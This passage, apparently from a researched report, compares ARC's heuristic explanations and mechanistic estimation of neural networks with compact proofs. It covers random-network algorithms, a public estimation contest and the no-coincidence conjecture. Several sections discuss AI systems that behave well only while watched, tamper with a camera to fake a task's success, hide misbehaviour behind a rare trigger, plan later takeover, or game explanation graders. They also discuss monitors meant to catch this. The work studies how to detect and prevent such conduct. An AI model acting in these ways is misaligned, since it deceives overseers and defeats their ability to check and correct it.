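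The method roughly matches or beats sampling for halfspaces and #3-SAT, apart from logarithmic factors in the running time. It still does worse than sampling for permanents of matrices with entries 0 and 1. Matching sampling is trivial when the entries are 1 and −1, because the terms in the permanent's sum are uncorrelated. ARC had counted that case among its solved problems in 2025. Most of this work exists only as internal notes that ARC has made public. One note goes slightly beyond fully random problems, with an algorithm that still works if an adversary chooses the sizes of certain coefficients, provided that their signs are random.

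### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied MLPs with random weights and random inputs, both drawn from normal distributions. Their algorithm uses the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output over these inputs, without running the network on any of them. Most theory of random networks instead fixes an input and averages over all the weights a network might have had, which describes a typical network.

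The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation that tracks cumulants up to some order *K*, where *K* = 1 means averages, *K* = 2 adds covariances, and so on. It works well in wide networks because the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the width. The formula for passing a covariance through a ReLU is an infinite sum over powers of that covariance, so the later terms hardly matter when the covariance is small.

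A neuron's variance does not shrink with width, though, so cutting the same sum short causes an error in the statistics of single neurons that persists as networks get wider. The team fixed this by directly calculating the statistics of each neuron's square, cube and higher powers. For odd *K*, they also track one extra number that summarises the next order. In an experiment, the error fell in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ with these two changes, but without them it stopped falling as the networks got wider.

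The other difficulty is the number of higher-order cumulants. The team found a way to write the table of third-order cumulants as a combination of smaller tables. The size of this factorised form grows with *n*² instead of *n*³, and it gives exactly the same answers with about *n* times less work, ignoring constant factors.

They proved that the factorised algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time O(*n*/ε²), while sampling takes O(*n*²/ε²), so the advantage grows with the width *n*. The theorem assumes a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though they expect to be able to remove the polynomial restriction. It also applies only when the target error is of order 1/*n*² or less. For a width of 256, that is roughly the accuracy of 65,000 random runs.

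The experiments used ReLU networks with widths of up to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. The team took the average over 17 billion random runs as the true answer. At width 256 and equal FLOPs, the factorised algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for 4. For 8 hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. The team conjectures that the error is at most proportional to (depth/width)ᴷ. If so, doubling the depth could multiply the error by 16 when *K* is 4, while the compute needed for a random run only doubles.

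These comparisons count FLOPs rather than running time, which favours the algorithm because the current code spends most of its time on operations that make up only a small part of the FLOP count. The counts also favour it by excluding some redundant FLOPs that a better implementation would avoid.

A more basic limit is that the theorem and the experiments concern the average error over random weights. A rare network could have a much larger error, and the theorem doesn't cover weights selected by training or by an adversary. The inputs must also follow a distribution that has a formula, and real text does not. Even for random weights, nobody knows how to match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when the estimate has to be extremely precise.

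The team also used the algorithm for training, because gradient descent can use its estimates in place of a measured loss. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without running any inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees stop applying once training has changed the weights.

### Estimating rare outputs

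ARC began studying rare events before it adopted the matching sampling principle. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small transformer language models would output a particular token when that token was too rare for random sampling to find. They compared two kinds of method. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects for having sampled those inputs more often than they would normally occur. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's logits and uses it to estimate the probability of a value that no sample has reached.

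Both methods did better than random sampling, but importance sampling did best. That was awkward for ARC because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the behaviour, and ARC hopes to manage without such examples.

In their 2026 work on random networks, Wu and colleagues ran a new test of rare-event estimation, using a method that shares features with activation extrapolation. They replaced the final ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, and the method tracked cumulants up to the third order. A similar number of FLOPs allowed 5,695 random samples, too few to usefully estimate probabilities below about 1 in 5,700, where guessing zero does better than sampling.

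For probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, the mechanistic estimate still had a relative error of under 30%. It beat the sampling baseline and three other baselines until the probabilities were nearly as small as 1 in 57 million. The 2024 results are for trained language models and the 2026 results are for random MLPs, so they don't contradict each other. It is still unknown whether cumulants would beat importance sampling on a trained model.

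### An open contest

In May 2026 ARC launched the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms, with AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron within a fixed budget of FLOPs. The score is the squared error on the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget used, or by a minimum share if the program uses less than that. Lower scores are better.

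Any method is allowed, including sampling. ARC acknowledged its own methods "break down as the depth grows", but strongly expected the best possible algorithm to be mechanistic.

The first phase, which opened in June, was a hard test of that expectation. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) describes networks with a width of 256 and 32 layers, four times as many layers as in the warm-up round. The budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times.

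Methods that run the network did best. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed set spread very evenly in all directions, which cut the score to less than a quarter of plain sampling's. The leading published entries built on the same idea, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey that a participant wrote with help from a language model.

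| Phase 1 entry | Method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | Random inputs | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread inputs | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi, best entry | Evenly spread inputs with a mechanistic correction | 0.91 |
| Entry in *Phase 1 write-up* | Cumulant propagation | 9.97 |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic entry | Cumulant propagation | 16.5 |

The two entries that relied on cumulants alone did worse than plain sampling, apparently because small errors build up across 32 layers. Another participant, trim_qewas, gave a similar method the true averages and covariances at every layer, which entrants don't have. It would have scored 0.55, better than any published entry in the table.

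Structural estimates still helped when combined with sampling. Team Puffi's best entry used a mechanistic estimate of the first layers to correct its sampled answer, which reduced the squared error by 17.6% in their tests. Better sets of evenly spread inputs may bring little further improvement. A participant called kaileh57 proved that, for idealised very wide networks, no other fixed set of about 66,000 positively weighted inputs could do noticeably better than the best known one.

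Methods that use fixed input sets also expose a weakness in ARC's rule of thumb for "mechanistic". They need no random sampling, but they still infer the network's behavior on all other inputs from a small number of runs.

These results are provisional, and the published entries may not be typical. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the first version of the survey, cites a participant who found 864 submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. AIcrowd has since removed the two entries with by far the lowest (best) scores, whose accuracy no published technique could explain. AIcrowd was still re-running the first-phase entries on unseen networks when it opened the second phase.

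For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to suit mechanistic methods. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), they did so because the best first-phase methods had tended to be variations of sampling, and wider, shallower networks would make cumulant methods more competitive. The new networks have 16 layers of width 1,024, and the budget again covers about 65,000 runs.

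Cumulant propagation now does far better than pure sampling. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, reports a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, more than 200 times lower than the score of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for pure sampling. This entry was around tenth on the public leaderboard in September. It tracks third-order cumulants in the factorised form that Wu and colleagues devised, which originally needed 3.7 times the allowed computation. 504aldo, who directed a language model that wrote all the code, reduced this to half the allowed amount, partly through an exact rearrangement of the calculation. Adding a rough formula for the fourth-order cumulants, with one adjustable number per layer, then halved the error. Later versions needed even less computation, in part because they merged the contributions of earlier layers.

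These are a participant's own figures on public networks, and a few of the method's constants were fitted to eight such networks. Nor do they overturn the first-phase result, because the two phases differ in the ratio of depth to width, which Wu and colleagues expected to matter most:

| Networks | Depth ÷ width | Cumulant propagation compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's experiments, 2 layers, width 256 | 1/128 | error about 1,000 times lower |
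| ARC's experiments, 4 layers, width 256 | 1/64 | error 10 to 100 times lower |
| ARC's experiments, 8 layers, width 256 | 1/32 | error higher once *K* reaches 4 |
| Contest, first phase, 32 layers, width 256 | 1/8 | scores 1.5 and 2.6 times higher |
| Contest, second phase, 16 layers, width 1,024 | 1/64 | score more than 200 times lower |

Contest scores also improve when an entry uses less of the budget, so they aren't directly comparable with the errors in ARC's experiments. The leaders of the second phase have achieved slightly lower errors than 504aldo with about 60% of the computation, but they haven't published their methods. Entries close on 17 October 2026, and AIcrowd will then rank the teams on networks they haven't seen.

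## Can explanations of trained networks be found, and can they be trusted?

Anyone can check a proof without trusting the person who found it, so its validity doesn't depend on how it was found. But a heuristic estimate depends on which structure people have pointed out, so cherry-picking arguments can distort it even if every argument is correct.

The effect can be large. In the earlier example, the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120 add up to 78, and the default estimate is 90. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. Someone who wants a high estimate can calculate only those nine, leave the other eleven at the default of 4.5 each, and get 109.5. Someone who wants a low estimate can calculate only the other eleven, which add up to 18, and get 58.5.

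The obvious remedy is to let anyone add more arguments. Researchers at ARC proposed in 2022 that whatever misleading arguments an opponent has presented against a true claim, some further argument should bring its probability back above zero. They didn't think a stronger guarantee was possible, because for some true claims an opponent can find a misleading reply to any supporting argument.

Calculating all twenty digits settles the dispute about them, but it is less clear that a good explanation of a trained network exists or that anyone could find one.

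### Does every surprising regularity have a reason?

ARC's confidence that explanations exist comes from the no-coincidence principle, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed. According to this principle, anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper from ARC, gives the example that if 3 turned out to make up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

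The history of mathematics gives some reason to think that explanations can be found. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that prime numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. The heuristic explanation is that the square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so if the primes and their powers together split evenly (with suitable weights), the primes alone must lean towards 3. The only proofs assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproven. ARC's researchers believe that mathematicians have adequately explained most of the regularities they have studied closely, although explaining Chebyshev's observation took many decades.

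The Hadamard conjecture is also a possible counterexample. It says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, recalls that he and his colleagues couldn't find any simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to thinking that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. In 2022 ARC's researchers named another possible counterexample, the consistency of strong axiom systems.

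The principle also needs a threshold for what counts as outrageous, which Hilton sets by how many bits it takes to specify the coincidence. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possible coincidences. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten should happen by chance, without needing a reason. A reason is needed only if such coincidences happen much more often than that.

### A version precise enough to be false

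ARC turned the principle into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are circuits made of gates that can all be run backwards. Let *C* be a reversible circuit that takes 3*n* bits and returns 3*n* bits. It has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier *V*, a program whose running time is polynomial in the size of its input, such that:

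1. For every circuit *C* with property *P*, there is an explanation π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, that makes *V* accept *C*.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no explanation makes *V* accept.

Property *P* would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit without structure. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The probability of none is about *e*^−1024, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

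Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. Under the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that a short explanation can convey.

The explanation doesn't have to prove that the property holds. If a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest without any pattern, the expected number of counterexamples is about one, so the property holds by luck for roughly 37% of such circuits. The verifier has to accept those, and since their structure alone doesn't distinguish them from the others, it will probably accept many circuits that lack the property. ARC allows this as long as the verifier accepts few random circuits.

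If the verifier could never make a mistake, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which says roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt that. Tolerating errors makes ARC's conjecture weaker, but it is not clear by how much. According to *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, it implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself under a plausible extra assumption. A verifier with a low enough error rate would make no mistakes at all, because there are only finitely many circuits of each size, but reaching that rate would take a stronger assumption. ARC thinks there is unlikely to be an easy proof that its conjecture is equivalent to NP = coNP.

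There is little direct evidence for or against the conjecture. ARC had to discard earlier versions of it. One was about ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but many random circuits do this anyway, and a verifier could test for it by running the circuit on a few inputs, without any explanation. Another, about counting triangles in random graphs, turned out to be true, but for an uninteresting reason. The informal notes *refuting NCP* take the view that the principle should hold for many compressible systems "for dumb reasons" but not in general.

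ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. Someone could still find evidence for it by designing a convincing verifier, or against it by finding a circuit that seems to resist explanation. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks can be explained and change its research direction.

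### Building the explanation during training

The conjecture is only that explanations exist, and an explanation that takes longer than the age of the universe to find would be useless for safety. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. ARC needs this second claim to be true if it is to explain networks that gradient descent has found.

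The "train and explain" form of the matching sampling principle is a more exact version of the second bet. Let *T* be a training algorithm that turns a random seed *s* into weights *T*(*s*). The seed determines the starting weights and the random choices of training data. For every *T* there should be an explaining algorithm *E* that takes the same seed and returns an explanation *E*(*s*), using at most a constant multiple of *T*'s computation. Given *T*(*s*) and *E*(*s*), the estimator should be as accurate as random sampling on average over seeds and contexts.

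ARC imagines *E* running alongside training and adding to the explanation as each update adds structure to the weights. If *E* took as much computation as *T*, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

The estimator doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. ARC gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many networks until it finds an unlucky one, whose average output is much higher than expected from its structure. *E* can detect this from the search but can't give a short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the claim without proof. An estimator that didn't would need more time, by a factor of the number of weights, and ARC doubts that this would be feasible.

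This partly solves the problem of cherry-picking. *E* is a fixed procedure that has to give accurate estimates across many training runs, so nobody can choose its arguments to get the answer they want for one network. But the guarantee holds only on average over runs. Anyone can check a compact proof about a particular network, whereas an explanation of that network is only as trustworthy as the algorithm that produced it.

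### Why not wait until training is finished?

ARC wants to follow networks through training because the structure of finished weights could in principle be hidden. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting programs so that, if two programs have the same size and input-output behaviour, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. If someone disguised a network's weights this way, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case. Michael Winer of ARC argues that updating an explanation with each new fact as the model learns it would avoid the problem. If a model learned that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, the estimate of the model's potential for catastrophe would then include that fact.

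This is a worst-case argument. Gradient descent does not deliberately obfuscate weights, so ordinary weights may be much easier to analyse. But Matolcsi raised a practical problem for any method that depends on observing training. A company might tell ARC that it no longer trains models from scratch and only fine-tunes a base model from 2024. He thought this could be fatal to the plan unless the company agreed to train a new model. The objection still applies, because later descriptions of the plan also depend on observing training.

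Such an explanation could be a compressed version of the weights, meaning a shorter program that quickly rebuilds them. ARC would first look for an estimator that works without an explanation on networks that can't be compressed in this way. For any other network, the explanation would be the compressed program, and the estimator would work from that instead of the weights. It is easy to check that the program rebuilds the weights, but the method relies on there being no shorter program that does so, which is harder to check. It is also unclear whether *E* could find the compression during training.

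### What ARC has managed on trained networks

ARC's first serious attempt on trained weights used an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and gradient descent trains only the second. Cumulant propagation probably fails here, because training can make the high-order cumulants, which the method drops, larger than the low-order ones.

ARC instead approximates the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation consists of the polynomial's coefficients, and it can include all the necessary ones if the hidden layer is wide enough. ARC believes it can learn these coefficients during training. The cumulants of the output are then infinite sums of products of the coefficients. Computing these sums by brute force is practical only when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. In 2025 ARC reported substantial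 progress on a faster method, but it had no complete solution even in theory and thought the method might be slower than sampling in practice.

ARC's AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, tests the same ability on networks in which training sets every weight. For the 32-weight network, ARC's hand-built analysis roughly matches the efficiency of sampling. For the 432-weight network, ARC has set an open challenge to design a method that estimates the network's accuracy with no more error than sampling for the same computation. Because one estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests averaging the squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, or over networks trained from different seeds.

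Several readers took up the challenge. One found that four of the neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another described how the network's internal state moves along a spiral whose angle encodes a position in the sequence. ARC asked the second reader for an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them by running the network. The reader then worked out which neurons stay active after a large input, which allows several steps to be combined into one matrix, but did not report an estimate that competes with sampling.

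These results fit what Winer admitted in June 2026, that ARC had no non-trivial example it fully understood. He wrote that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Which facts need explaining?

Matolcsi's main doubt concerns facts that a network learns from data. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text usually did, and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. We have to take such facts as given when we explain the network. But if we can also take it as given that the model behaves well whenever we ask it to, the explanation won't protect us against a model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

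In 2025 ARC hoped that a suitable score for explanations would determine how much effort to put into explaining each fact. Matolcsi's counterexample is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the connection between them. If the score rewards deeper explanations, the search may put all its effort into rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the facts that matter for deception. One defender of ARC replied that gradient descent already makes such trade-offs during training. Matolcsi answered that a model can learn to predict well without anyone solving the problem of scheming. An explanation has to reveal scheming even when that barely helps explain the model's performance.

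Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. For instance, it should be possible to predict from a chess model's workings how much less often the model wins after losing its queen. ARC no longer intends to choose which facts to explain. Instead, one explanation, about as large as the model, would describe the model's learned structure. An estimator that gets more accurate with more computing time would handle the unimportant details.

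The method would still have to learn facts about the data from samples, preferring simple facts. A few parameters are enough to store the link between "Barack" and "Obama", but the claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should not adopt it as a basic fact.

This addresses the problem of where to draw the line, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a purely computational task by calling it an unexplainable regularity. But it makes the technical problem harder, and the evidence that this problem can be solved comes from the trained networks discussed above. Christiano accepts that ARC must still decide which facts about the data to model. He proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss, which should cover at least everything the model itself could have learned.

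Hilton at first hoped heuristic explanations could be useful without settling the question of learned facts. He later agreed with Matolcsi that every realistic alignment application must address it, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data. He expects the question to become easier once a working notion of explanation exists.

### Data and tools outside the network

ARC's method is not allowed to sample the model's behaviour, but it has to sample the world to find out, for example, how often people ask for homework help. Winer justifies this by arguing that training has optimised the model to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, whereas nobody has optimised nature to do so. In his simple example, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. One can estimate the mean from samples, then use that estimate and the network's weights to calculate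 its average output. This is more accurate than averaging the network's outputs on the same samples, although the squared error still shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of samples.

A mathematician who reviewed the agenda in 2026 objected that not all inputs come from nature anymore, since users paste in text from other models and AI agents send messages to each other. The objection is correct about Winer's justification, which ARC had already qualified by mentioning data poisoning. Sampling is still useful because samples show how common a kind of input is, whoever wrote it. But the objection matters if a model can influence its future inputs, which may then include triggers absent from the samples.

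It is also hard to explain a model that succeeds by using a Python interpreter or asking people for help, because the explanation must cover why the interpreter and the people are reliable. Often the only short explanation of what an agent does refers to its goals. For example, we expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. Matolcsi points out that this reasoning is dangerous when applied to an AI whose job is to make sure a camera shows a diamond in a vault, because a competent AI might do that job by guarding the diamond or by tampering with the camera.

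In response, Christiano proposes modeling the environment with the same flexible methods used in machine learning, training them to predict what the tools will do. He concedes that if an AI builds another AI, ARC's methods can't guarantee that the new one will be aligned. Neither he nor Matolcsi has a rule for how much of an explanation may rest on an agent's goals.

### When the right output has the wrong cause

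ARC intends to solve the diamond problem with mechanistic anomaly detection, which means explaining why a model's outputs normally look safe and then flagging any input on which they look safe for a different reason. Let *C* be 1 if a detector judges an output catastrophic, and let *A* be 1 if the output looks safe for an unusual reason, with each being 0 otherwise. ARC would train the model to minimise the average of max(*C*, *A*), which penalises tampering with the camera as well as visibly losing the diamond.

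The proposal has two serious problems. The detector could raise many false alarms, because honest behaviour in a new situation may also have an unusual cause. It would also miss a model that behaved well throughout training only because it planned to seize power later, since that plan would be the usual reason for its good behaviour. Winer says that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture and that he can't explain how it would work. ARC has mostly set it aside while it tries to explain why models perform well, so Matolcsi's objections to it remain unanswered.

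Estimating the probability of catastrophe directly has a related weakness. A model could wait to misbehave until an input contained the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. The probability of this on ordinary inputs is practically zero, and could be smaller than the estimator's errors. ARC wants its search for dangerous inputs to cover such cases even when nobody can construct the input, but lists this as an unsolved technical issue. Hilton said the objections that worried him most were missed signals of this kind, false alarms, and facts learned from data.

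Matolcsi gives the ambitious plan about a 0% chance of working, and says ARC's researchers usually gave it 10–20%. In 2026, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

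## Do compact proofs and heuristic arguments compete or complement each other?

They mostly complement each other, because researchers use them to answer different questions. The researchers also disagree less than their methods suggest. Neither ARC nor Gross expects useful proofs about today's large models as they stand. Gross told Filan that he saw a chance for proofs only where the stakes are high enough for developers to change the model to make proofs easier. Otherwise, a proof would amount to running the model on every input and merging a few near-identical cases, such as two sentences that differ only in how a word is capitalised. He expected most interpretability results more complicated than that to "completely destroy the bound".

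ARC responds by giving up the guarantee, and it calls heuristic explanations "a natural extension of provable guarantees". This description has some support, since a good heuristic estimator should respect proofs and the best explanation of Hilton's circuit was itself a proof. But ARC has not yet achieved this extension, because nobody has built an estimator with all the properties it wants.

Gross sees heuristic arguments as proofs about the structured parts of a network, plus a default assumption or random sampling for the parts nobody can prove anything about. He told Filan that this is "not at all" ARC's view. ARC starts by presuming independence everywhere and treats structure as a correction. In Gross's version, one could still say exactly which parts of the conclusion rest on proof. He began with proofs partly because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof and how to combine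 proofs, whereas someone combining probabilistic results has to decide whether they are independent.

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI want formal guarantees that AI systems are safe. Louis Jaburi presented compact proofs in their seminar series on AI systems with "quantitative safety guarantees". A proved upper bound on how often a model fails is a guarantee of this kind even if the bound is loose, whereas a heuristic estimate comes with no guarantee.

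Filan wasn't sure whether these advocates want proofs about an AI or about what it produces, such as code. Gross thinks the products are a much better target. For a critical job, a general model could write a small program, and people could then prove things about that program. Filan objected that nobody has fully automated the jobs of pilots and air traffic controllers, so some critical systems may need to be large and messy. Gross agreed that this was plausible, and said that in that case he would simplify the model, work out its principles, and have an AI write a new system that follows them but is easier to verify.

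### The two methods side by side

| | Compact proof | Heuristic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The network's accuracy is at least *b* | The network's accuracy is about *b*, given the structure found so far |
| Baseline to beat | Running the network on every input | Running it on random inputs, with the same computation |
| Score | Proof length and bound tightness | Squared error for a given amount of computation, or total surprise in bits |
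| Unexplained parts | Assume they do as much harm as possible | Presume they are unrelated |
| How it fails | The bound is true but too low to be useful | The estimate is too high or too low, possibly without any warning |
| Must a person understand the explanation? | Not to check it, though people have worked out the structure by hand so far | No, and it may be as large as the network and unreadable |
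| Largest networks handled | Trained toy networks with one attention layer, or one hidden layer of 128 neurons | Random MLPs with 16 layers of width 1,024, but only tiny trained networks |

Random weights contain no learned structure to explain, so the last row doesn't show that heuristic explanations are ahead. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the work to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and training as the inductive step. ARC expects the inductive step, which would involve updating the estimator's explanation throughout training, to be much harder.

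As Gross told Filan, a compact proof doesn't require knowing how someone trained the network, whereas a probabilistic method may require knowing what distribution the weights came from. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can match any other estimation procedure, but only with access to the training run or another process that selected the weights. An outside auditor who has only the finished weights could therefore use a compact proof but perhaps not a heuristic explanation.

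### Assurance against rare failures

Bounds on average accuracy help little with rare failures. For the four-number networks, the cubic proof's average bound of 95.3% still allows about 790,000 failures among the 16.8 million inputs, while the networks actually fail on about 13,000. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, the bound would have to be above 99.9999%.

Gross's remedy, giving more weight to the cases that matter, changes only the probabilities in the formula for the overall bound:

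> *b* = *p*₁*b*₁ + *p*₂*b*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*b*ₙ

Here *b*ᵢ is the bound for case *i* and *p*ᵢ is the probability of that case. If a proof guarantees 98% accuracy on 99.9% of inputs and nothing on the remaining 0.1%, the overall bound is 97.9%. Giving the rare inputs half the weight lowers the bound to 49%, and giving them all of it lowers the bound to zero.

Gross thinks this works for most proofs, because they nearly always begin by dividing the inputs into cases. But reweighting can't improve the bound for any single case, and a network may perform worst on rare inputs. The Max-of-K networks, for example, copy the smallest numbers unreliably because sequences containing only small numbers were very rare in training.

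A proof that covers every case can rule out more than the property it states. Gross's example is a web browser that provably never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. The same proof rules out attackers running arbitrary code in the browser, since they could use that code to print. Knowing that unprompted printing is very rare would not rule this out, because an attacker would look for the rare input that causes it. Similarly, a tiny estimated probability of catastrophe on ordinary inputs does not rule out rare inputs that cause one, which is why ARC also wants to search for the most dangerous inputs.

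For a large model, it is also unclear what to prove. Gross suggests using a second model to judge whether each output is safe, and proving that it would approve the first model's outputs on random sequences up to some length. ARC wants to estimate much the same quantity with its catastrophe detector. In both plans the model might fool the judge. ARC hopes to catch this through anomaly detection, while Gross hopes that a short enough proof would show why the outputs look good. Filan said such a proof would solve so much that he had become more pessimistic about ever getting one, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

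Estimates have a use in training that vacuous bounds don't. Ordinary training may never sample a rare but disastrous event, so the model doesn't learn to avoid it. ARC proposes training on a mechanistic estimate of the loss, which could account for the event before it has ever happened. A bound that stays at zero couldn't guide training in this way. So far, ARC has tried this only on a very small network.

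### A target that an automated interpreter can't game

Gross's interest shifted from proving things to grading explanations because proofs are so hard to get, while attempting one already shows interpretability researchers where their understanding is weakest. He also had automation in mind. In *Compact Proofs* (2024), slides from a Topos Institute talk that argued for a metric for grading explanations, his team asked whether people could build a trustworthy automated system for explaining models if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow.

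A powerful system rewarded for explanations that look right may learn to make them look right whether or not they are. With compact proofs, the system would submit a proof, made up of a program and an argument, and a computer would check both parts. A wrong interpretation can't make the bound false, so the system can improve its score only by proving a higher bound or using less computation.

This target also has weaknesses. If every bound the system can prove is 0%, it gets no signal about which explanations are better. Someone also has to decide how to trade accuracy against computation, because otherwise the system could submit a trivial proof of 0% or a brute-force proof. And people might learn nothing from reading the winning proof. Gross answers that a sufficiently compact proof would at least establish that an explanation exists, though it would still need translating into terms people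 understand. To make that easier, he suggests separating the part of the proof about how an idealised network works from the part showing that the real network is close to it.

An estimate could play this role only partly. A higher proved lower bound on accuracy is always better, so one can compare two proofs without knowing the true accuracy. An estimate may be too high or too low, so grading it requires the true answer or a good approximation. The interpreter could also write the answers into its explanation. ARC prevents this by asking about more random contexts than an explanation could list.

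That works for questions that random sampling can answer, but not for a failure that happens once in a trillion runs, because nobody has a true figure to grade against. One would have to trust that an interpreter which does well on measurable questions also does well on the others. This is close to the inference from seen to unseen behaviour that ARC forbids inside its estimators. A proof that the explaining algorithm is accurate would avoid the problem, but ARC has a theorem of that kind only for random networks.

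Even so, matching sampling is a practical standard for much of interpretability. According to the summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the matching sampling principle could give mechanistic interpretability a formal definition tied to practical value.

Other researchers want to automate interpretability without either proofs or estimates of performance. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) score explanations by their faithfulness and complexity, and describe a way to restructure a model into simpler parts without changing what it computes. They argue theoretically that compressing the model this way makes explanations more concise and closer to how people think. Such explanations may suit a reader better than a proof would, but a good score doesn't guarantee anything about the model's accuracy.

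### Proved structure and presumed noise

A hybrid method would prove what it can about the structured parts of a network and estimate the effect of the rest, much as Gross and colleagues had suggested for structureless noise. The gain could be large in the Max-of-K network, where using the Frobenius norms of the four leftover matrices gives a proven upper bound of 2,732 on the spread of the leftover attention scores, while the actual spread is 1.85.

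A rough calculation from the same norms gives a very different figure if we presume that the entries are unrelated:

1. The proved limit includes a factor of √2, so the product of the four norms is about 1,930.
2. Each of the three multiplications should shrink the result by a factor of about √32, because most of the terms cancel. The whole product should therefore have a norm of about 10.7.
3. Spread over 4,096 entries, this makes a typical entry about 0.17.
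4. The widest gap within any of the 64 rows should be about six times that, or roughly 1.

This estimate is a little over half the true spread, while the proved limit is almost 1,500 times too large. But because the estimate is too low, a proof that relied on it would underestimate the harm the leftovers can do.

Knowing the exact spread of the noise would close only part of the gap to 99.92%. It would raise the quadratic QK proof's average bound from 31.6% to about 70%, which is what the plain sub-cubic proof gets by multiplying out the leftover terms in full. The rest of the gap comes from other worst-case assumptions, such as those about the smaller numbers in the sequence.

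The strength of the hybrid's result depends on how the noise is treated. If a checker samples rows of the leftover matrix, as Filan proposed, the result can still hold with a stated confidence. If we only presume that the noise is unstructured, the result becomes that accuracy is at least 70% unless the noise has structure nobody has noticed.

ARC would not count the sampled version as mechanistic, because ARC allows an estimator to choose at random what to examine but not to assume that the rest looks the same. A mechanistic checker could use its measurements of the sampled rows but would have to leave all the other rows at their default estimate.

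Nobody appears to have built the hybrid Gross describes. Wu's heuristic estimate for the Max-of-K network is the closest, but it keeps none of the cubic proof's guarantee, even for the structured parts. BlockCert is closer in one respect, because it proves part of its result and measures the rest, but it does this for every part of the network and doesn't separate structure from noise.

### What AI-written proofs change

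AI systems that write formal proofs make proofs easier to find, which could matter a great deal for compact proofs. Nearly all the work in a compact proof goes into error terms, and Gross told Filan that the fiddly techniques from the Max-of-K proofs turned up again in the modular-addition and group-operation work. Long, repetitive arguments like these are good candidates for automation.

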